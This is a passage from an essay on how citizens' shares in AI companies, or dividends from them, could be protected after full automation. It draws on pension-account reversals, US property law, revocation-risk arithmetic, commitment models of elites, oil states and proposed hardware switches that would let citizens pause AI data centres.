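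Morales's choice makes political sense. Hundreds of thousands of older people already received the payment and would have noticed immediately if it stopped, whereas no Bolivian had a share certificate to lose. In Argentina, by contrast, most account holders were still waiting for their first payment. A benefit that voters already spend may be safer than a larger asset that they can't use for decades.

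Still, Bolivia doesn't prove that personal title is weak, because citizens could not sell, vote or bequeath their part of the fund and so never owned it as people own shares. The payment also survived during a gas boom. HelpAge International's *Bolivia (Plurinational State of)*, an undated country profile, shows it reaching everyone aged 60 and over, but Morales, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Repensar un sistema de protección social*, warn that inflation has eroded it during the country's economic crisis. A government can take away the value of a cash payment by not raising it as prices rise.

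### What American law protects

In the United States, a citizen's legal protection depends on the form of the claim. Congress can cut Social Security by passing an ordinary law, even though it is the most popular American benefit and its recipients have paid taxes towards it for decades.

The leading case is *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor moved from Bulgaria to the United States in 1913 and began to receive a pension in 1955. In 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939. A 1954 law ended benefits for people deported on such grounds, so he lost his pension. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that he had no "accrued property right" to it. Congress had reserved the right to change the Social Security Act, and the Court thought that fixed property rights would deprive the system of "flexibility and boldness in adjustment to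 ever-changing conditions".

A court can strike down a benefit cut only if the law draws a "patently arbitrary" distinction with no rational justification. In 1971 the Supreme Court added that paying payroll taxes doesn't restrict Congress's power to set benefits. Recipients can still demand what the law currently promises. The Congressional Research Service (2014) calls this a legal entitlement whose terms Congress can change.

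A contractual right is harder to take away. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Court ruled that Congress could not, merely to save money, cancel insurance policies it had sold to soldiers in the First World War. The judges in Nestor's case distinguished his pension from an annuity, whose buyer has paid for a contractual right. A public fund could in principle sign such a contract with each citizen.

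The takings clause of the Fifth Amendment protects shares held in a person's own name, because it requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the clause to raisins, after the government had demanded 47% of growers' crop in one year to support prices. The Court distinguished the 1929 case about Maryland's oysters because the oysters had belonged to the state before anyone gathered them. That reasoning would help citizens who owned AI shares, as well as today's shareholders if they challenged Sanders's tax.

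| Form of the claim | What it takes to end it | What citizens could demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit under a statute | Ordinary law | Payments due under the law until it changes |
| Fund set up by statute | Ordinary law | Nothing from the assets, which the government owns |
| Fund in the US Constitution | Two-thirds of both chambers and 38 states | Whatever the amendment guarantees |
| Shares in a citizen's own name | Law and payment of compensation | Market value when the government takes them |

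A government that bought out citizens after a crash would normally owe them only the depressed price as compensation, and they would lose their votes and any later recovery. The clause gives little protection against taxes and none against a board that keeps the profits. It does not guarantee a market for the shares or stop a company from diluting them.

### What is an insecure payment worth?

Even a small risk of revocation makes a lifelong payment much less valuable. Suppose a scheme will pay an amount D in a year's time, and later payments will grow at a rate g. Each year after that first payment, there is a chance h that somebody ends the scheme permanently. For a person who discounts future money at a rate r, the payments are worth approximately:

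Present value = D / (r + h − g)

In the formula, h acts like extra interest. Money due in ten years is worth less today because it comes late, and less again because the scheme could end in any of the nine years before then. Adding up the discounted payments gives the formula, apart from a tiny term, h times g. The formula works only when r + h is greater than g.

With a yearly payment of $1,000, a discount rate of 5% and no growth, a completely safe scheme is worth $1,000 / 0.05, or $20,000. A 5% yearly risk that the scheme ends doubles the denominator to 0.10 and halves the value to $10,000.

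| Yearly chance of revocation | Value of $1,000 a year | Chance of lasting 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $20,000 | 100% |
| 1% | $16,667 | 74% |
| 2% | $14,286 | 55% |
| 5% | $10,000 | 21% |
| 10% | $6,667 | 4% |

The third column shows the chance of surviving 30 years, which is the chance of surviving one year raised to the 30th power. A 2% annual risk gives 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. That risk would seem negligible in any one year, but a 20-year-old who relied on the scheme would have only a slightly better than even chance of still having it at 50.

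The history of pension accounts gives a rough idea of how often reversals happen. By the dates in the ILO study by Ortiz and colleagues, the 30 national systems ran for a total of about 360 years, counting each until its reversal or until 2018. Eighteen were reversed, a rate of about 5% a year. The study classes nine of those reversals as ending the accounts altogether, a rate of about 2% a year. Venezuela, Ecuador and Nicaragua repealed their laws before the accounts were properly running, and leaving them out lowers the rates to about 4% and 1.4%.

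These rates may overstate the risk in a rich country with stable courts, and may understate it for a scheme worth a large part of national income, because a government would gain much more by taking it. Most of the reversals came in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, when many people had lost savings or jobs, so an average also understates the risk in the years when a payment matters most.

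A partial cut lowers the value of a payment less than ending it would. If revocation halved the payment, a 5% yearly risk would lower its value from $20,000 to $15,000. Growth can also offset the risk. A payment that grew by 2% a year and faced a 2% yearly risk of ending would be worth about as much as a safe payment that never grew.

### Making revocation expensive

At a 5% risk of being taken away, a dividend of $1,000 a year is worth no more than a guaranteed $500. A government that could bind its successors could therefore give citizens equal value for half the money. But every way of binding them makes it harder to correct a mistake or respond to an emergency.

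If citizens hold shares in their own names, a government has to pay to get them back. But a government that handed out all its AI shares in 2027 would have none left for a child born in 2030. It would have to buy more, tax somebody or leave younger people without a stake. A common fund can include each new generation automatically, although its designers may choose not to, as in Bolivia's first scheme.

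A constitutional fund can serve people who aren't born yet and is hard to raid. It is also slow to change if the investment rules turn out badly or a disaster creates an urgent need for the money. Alaska's constitution protects the principal but not the dividend. An amendment could protect both, but legislators would then have to cover budget shortfalls entirely from other sources.

If payments start early, people will miss them if they are taken away, which seems to have helped protect them in Bolivia. But the fund grows less because it can't reinvest what it has paid out. At a 7% return, each $1,000 paid out today leaves the fund about $7,600 smaller in 30 years. A locked account, such as the Child Trust Fund, keeps that growth but gives its owner little reason to think about it. Sweden's wage-earner funds never paid individuals anything, and few people defended them.

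The assets a fund holds also affect how tempting it is to take. Governments in Argentina, Hungary and Poland could cancel their own bonds, so taking the accounts reduced their debts overnight. They could have sold foreign shares but could not have cancelled them. A fund without domestic government bonds would remove this temptation, but it would lose a fairly safe investment and might make the government's borrowing more expensive.

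A simpler safeguard would let people keep their stake or dividend unless they agree to give it up. If Polish law had kept members in the private pension funds unless they asked to leave, many more would probably have stayed. But a later parliament could repeal such a rule, and Hungary got almost everyone to leave its private funds by threatening their state pensions, so the rule would work best in a constitution or a contract.

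None of this stops a company from draining the value of shares that citizens still hold. To guard against this, its charter could require a minimum dividend and give outside shareholders a veto over deals with the founder's other businesses. But the company would then have less freedom to save cash in a bad year, and it might lose a good deal because shareholders took too long to approve it.

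## What would protect citizens' shares if their work were not needed?

A constitution or a court ruling protects shares only if somebody enforces it. Suppose an AI company deletes ten million citizens from its shareholder register. They sue, and a judge orders the company to restore them. If the company refuses, the judge needs officials to freeze its bank accounts and perhaps police to enter its offices. Today the judge, the officials and the police are all people. Their salaries come from taxes, they are expected to follow the law as part of their profession, and some have relatives who own the same shares.

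Full automation could replace officials and police with machines, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone would still enforce citizens' claims to their shares, and about how much power the shares would give people even if courts enforced every claim.

### Reasons to expect the protection to fail

Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments rely on cooperation in ways that are easy to overlook. Most people pay their taxes without being forced to, and officials decide how strictly to apply a rule. AI could do the officials' work, and it could predict protests and stop them early. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, ordinary people might no longer understand the law well enough to bring a case.

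The usual remedy is to tax AI companies and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues object that people who live on payments from the state depend on it more than before, so "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans". Shares in a citizen's own name reduce this dependence because the company pays the dividend, but they don't remove it, because the state still runs the courts that enforce ownership.

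In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect governments to cut public spending once machines generate nearly all income and do the policing. A country that taxed AI heavily to support its people might also fall behind a rival that did not.

This argument better explains why a government would neglect its citizens than why it would seize their shares. A government can neglect schools by doing nothing, but to cancel shares it has to act openly, which gives millions of people the same grievance. However, shares can also become worth little to citizens without any open act, for example if the company keeps its profits instead of paying them out.

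The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects owners of capital to lose control even if their property rights survive. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares these owners to Europe's landed aristocrats, who had most of the capital and much of the political power when the Industrial Revolution began. Over the next 100 to 200 years, the aristocrats lost their dominance, in many countries peacefully, because factories and railways grew much faster than farms.

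Owners of today's companies could miss the new fortunes in the same way, since an index fund can't buy shares in a start-up whose founders aren't selling. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, according to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. If the original owners' share of the economy fell by 1% in each round of growth, it would halve after 69 rounds. If it fell by half each time, they would have about 3% of their original share left after five.

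One reply to *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong notes that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another lists owners who did much worse, including French royals and Native American chiefs. A third argues that the comparison with aristocrats fails if AI systems reliably serve their owners, because aristocrats never had industrialists who worked only to enrich them. That argument is persuasive for people who own advanced AI systems, but a citizen with a few index-fund units would not have an AI system working only for them.

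Millidge expects that most people will live much better than they do now and that welfare payments will continue, while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero. On this view, citizens' shares would stop giving them leverage long before they stopped providing an income.

### Promises that lapse

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich elites gave the vote to people who would tax them because they feared revolution and nobody would have believed a mere promise to share the money. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% by 1927.

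A small example shows why. In a country that lasts for two periods, citizens earn 10 and a small elite earns 50 in each period. In the first period, a crisis gives citizens a chance to revolt. A revolt would destroy more than half the economy, leaving citizens with 25 in each period and the elite with nothing. By the second period, the crisis has passed and revolt is impossible. The elite can pay citizens at most 20 a period, because a higher tax would lead its members to hide their income.

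The elite promises to pay 20 in each period. Citizens know it will have no reason to pay in the second, so they expect 40 in total and revolt, which would give them 50. If the elite gives them the vote instead, they can set the tax themselves in both periods and get 60. The elite then keeps 30 a period, whereas a revolt would leave it with nothing.

| What citizens have | First period | Second period | Total |
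| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A promise of payments | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A successful revolt | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| The vote | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Shares that courts protect | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Shares that the elite can take back | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The last two rows extend the example to shares that pay 20 a period. If citizens believed they would keep the shares with probability p, they would expect 40 + 20p, so they would accept the shares instead of revolting only if p was above one half. Shares can therefore replace a transfer of power only if someone other than the elite is likely to enforce them.

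In the full model, the chance to revolt arises at random. If it arises often, the elite keeps paying people without giving up any power, because it will soon face the threat again. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. If the threat is rare, only the vote will satisfy people. If it never returns, the elite has no reason to offer payments or the vote. This last case fairly describes a country whose police and army are machines that obey the elite.

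*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on why capitalism survives its crises, calls the welfare state a "commitment technology" and says that redistribution stays at its level only because it "is held there by political work". The paper also suggests modelling an elite that doesn't know how much people will tolerate before they revolt. A government in that position might pay more than necessary to be safe. With AI surveillance, it could estimate much more precisely how little it had to pay.

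Citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, so the model's most important assumption may be that nobody can take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by saying that people are hard to exclude once they have votes and parties. In their later book (2006), they stress that political institutions determine who will hold power in future as well as who gets money today. But people are hard to exclude partly because they can strike and riot, and full automation would make both less effective.

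Historians have other explanations for the spread of the vote, including changes in the elite's values and competition between elite factions. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that these factors contributed, especially to votes for women, but consider the threat of revolution the main cause in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. If values mattered more than Acemoglu and Robinson think, citizens have a better chance of keeping the vote after they lose the ability to strike.

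Owners of AI companies face a commitment problem too. Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson found that harmful institutions often persist because of this problem, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024). A founder might give up control in return for a guarantee that the public would never tax away the rest of their fortune. But citizens who had gained control could break that guarantee, so the founder may prefer to keep control.

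### People whom rich countries already support

Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour employers value little, such as the elderly, disabled and destitute. They explain how these payments could continue without any pressure from workers. If one rich person evaded taxes, courts funded by the other rich people's taxes would make that person pay, so each of them keeps paying. They accept that people might want a firmer guarantee than an arrangement among the wealthy.

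Pensioners are a weak test of this argument, because they vote in large numbers and have working relatives who would otherwise have to support them. Poor families with children have fewer allies. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, an American think tank, calculates that cash assistance reached 68 of every 100 such families in 1996 and 21 in 2020. Congress changed the programme in 1996, mainly to push parents into work. That reason would not apply if there were no jobs, but the cuts show how far support can shrink when recipients have little influence.

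Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for poor people who are elderly, blind or disabled, provides payments that rise with prices. But a single recipient can't have more than $2,000 in savings and most other assets, and that limit hasn't risen since 1989. So a rich country can support people for decades while requiring them to own almost nothing.

After full automation, most voters would need support, not just a minority. That should make the payments much safer as long as elections decide who governs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of company for AI agents, predicts that "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." It doesn't explain what would stop a government from ignoring voters, which is the point Kulveit and colleagues dispute.

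Trammell argues that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts. The state would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. But capital would move abroad more easily. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, after one raises its tax, reinvests all profits in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return.

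Payments can also shrink relative to capital income without anyone cutting them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which capital's share of national income approaches 100%. In the model, giving people capital can produce the same distribution of income as paying them a basic income funded by a capital tax. But the basic income has to rise as fast as capital income, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby for it to rise more slowly. If a payment began at 20% of capital income and grew by 5% a year while capital income grew by 10%, after 20 years it would be more than two and a half times as large but only about 8% of capital income.

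Citizens with their own shares would not have to win that argument every year, but they would still need the state to protect the shares. Economic models often assume this protection. In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit criticises economists for assuming that the basic structures of today's economy would survive AGI.

### Would large owners protect small ones?

Very rich people need secure property more than anyone, so they might hesitate to let a government or company cancel small shareholdings, in case their own were next. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument about robots in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). People who retire to a foreign country have little to offer it, so they mostly need it to be law-abiding enough to respect their property. Hanson thought humans could live well as the retired neighbours of powerful robots if the robots used the same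 law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans.

Zimbabwe's experience supports the idea that taking property from one group can hurt others. From 2000 the government seized most of the country's large white-owned farms. Banks could no longer rely on farmland as security for loans, and lending to farmers collapsed. The economy shrank by more than a third within a decade, though bad monetary policy caused much of the decline.

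Governments have also taken one group's property without alarming everyone else. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to white citizens by lottery. In 1838, after a treaty that most Cherokee rejected, soldiers drove out nearly all who remained. White Georgians had no reason to fear for their own farms, and thousands of them gained land. In 1942 the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from their homes on the West Coast. Many had to sell farms and shops within days for very little, some of them to neighbours.

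Owners seem to object to the taking of other people's shares when they think theirs could be next, and much less when the victims clearly belong to a separate group. Citizens who got free shares from the government would be easy to single out, especially if they held a special class of share. They would be safer if they held the same shares, in the same kinds of account, as pension funds and billionaires, although a company's records could still show which owners had paid for their shares.

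The temptation to cancel citizens' shares also grows with the size of their stake. If a company cancelled citizens' 5% stake, every other owner's percentage would grow by about a twentieth. Those owners would lose overall if the cancellation cut the company's value by more than 5%, which is easy to imagine. If citizens owned half of the company, cancelling their shares would double everyone else's percentage, and the other owners would gain unless the company lost more than half its value. So large owners have the weakest reason to respect citizens' shares when the stake is big enough for citizens to live on.

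### Oil states that pay their citizens

A government funded by oil needs its people's work less than most governments do, so oil states offer a partial test. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian. Low taxes and generous spending seemed to reduce demands for a say in government, and oil money also paid for security forces.

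Haber and Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases since the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only around 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took over the oilfields in the 1970s. If they are right, the danger comes mainly from a government that collects the money itself, which is an argument for putting AI shares in citizens' own accounts instead of a state fund.

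Rulers with oil money sometimes provide for their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), by Eibl and Hertog, compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who fear rebellion share more of the money, and Oman's sultan had fought a serious one until the mid-1970s.

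This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites provide benefits to citizens. But Oman kept improving its services for decades after the rebellion ended, so benefits can outlast the threat that prompted them, though the sultan may still have feared another revolt. When protests broke out in 2011, he promised 50,000 new public jobs.

Kuwaitis have had both large state benefits and a parliament that could question ministers and force them out. In early 2011 the government gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, and free basic food for more than a year. It said this was to celebrate national anniversaries, though the announcement came days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president. In May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many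 of them women who had gained it through marriage. If people who lost their citizenship also lost their shares in AI, a government could take away those shares by revoking citizenship.

Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti found in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (2019) that most countries became less democratic after such discoveries, but countries that were already very democratic did not. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also treats Norway as an exception to the political dangers that arise when workers own little capital. This is encouraging for rich democracies that come to live on AI profits.

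The experience of oil states is only a partial test, however, because oil has never made citizens unnecessary. Norwegians work and pay taxes like other Europeans. Even in Kuwait, where foreigners do most of the private-sector jobs, citizens run the ministries and serve in the army. Drago and Laine add that oil states have a reason to develop other industries because they know their oil may run out, while a state living on AI would have no such reason.

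### Acting while people still have leverage

*Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The commitment problem suggests that passing a law early isn't enough, because later parliaments can repeal a tax passed in 2027 once workers have lost the power to object. People who bargain early should therefore ask for something that will still give them power later. Voting shares, a veto over changes to a company's charter, or a constitutional right that citizens can enforce in court would protect them more than a larger yearly payment.

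Trammell gives a related reason for spreading capital itself, which is to keep power in many hands. If machines do all the work and large investors get better returns, it is more efficient for the state to own everything and share the income equally, so spreading power would be the main reason to keep private property.

People may see little need for shares while they are still able to insist on them. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that workers' share of income in each of 12 industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages. If so, automation could lower that share while raising pay, and workers whose pay has just gone up are unlikely to strike for a stake in an AI company. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do everything.

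Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a breakdown of democracy caused by extreme economic concentration as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome. Like fire insurance, broad ownership would have to be in place before the disaster, and it could be worthwhile even for people who expect democracy to survive.

### Physical control

Trammell compares people's power with their fitness. Physical work used to keep people fit as a by-product, and when machines took over that work, many people started going to the gym. Society could likewise deliberately replace the power that people got from work. According to Trammell, "real power" can come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy things. This idea underlies the switches that he and Ho suggest, which would let each citizen stop a valuable machine.

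A remote off switch could help protect citizens' shares when courts can't. CNN reported that in 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and shipped some of it to Chechnya. No court could have recovered it, but the dealer locked the machines remotely. This denied the thieves much of the benefit, although they could still sell the machines for parts or look for a way around the lock, and the dealer got nothing back.

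Trammell and Ho don't say how to build the switches. Related engineering proposals exist for AI chips, though they would give control to governments or manufacturers. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, describes enforcing export controls with chips that would stop working properly unless they regularly received a new licence.

Citizens could in principle issue such licences together. Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to divide a secret key so that, for example, any 75 of 125 people can use it but 74 can't. An assembly of citizens could hold the pieces and renew the licences every month. If a company cancelled citizens' shares, the assembly could stop its data centres by refusing to renew the licences. This would resemble a strike more closely than individual switches do, because a citizen acting alone who turned off one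 machine among millions would lose income and achieve almost nothing.

Hospitals, power grids and water systems might depend on the same data centres, so a refusal could kill people. A foreign government could bribe or threaten the people who held the key, and hackers would try to steal it. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected the idea in a 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that such controls would create weaknesses for attackers to exploit. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to say so, since foreign customers don't want chips that somebody else can turn off.

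A right to destroy equipment would be worse than a right to pause it. Citizens could end a pause after a deal, as strikers go back to work, but they couldn't undo the destruction of a data centre. An owner who destroyed one would also lose the income it produced, so companies might not believe the threat. Even a pause would be hard to keep up if citizens lived on dividends and had few savings, just as workers without a strike fund can't stay out for long.

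Companies could also weaken the switches by building machines without them. Suppose citizens control a fifth of all AI equipment, the total doubles every year, and none of the new machines have switches. After five years citizens would control about 0.6%. To prevent this, a law would have to require switches in every new machine, and inspectors would have to check the factories. Citizens would again depend on the state to enforce their rights, but as long as it did, they could also stop the machines if it tried to take their shares.
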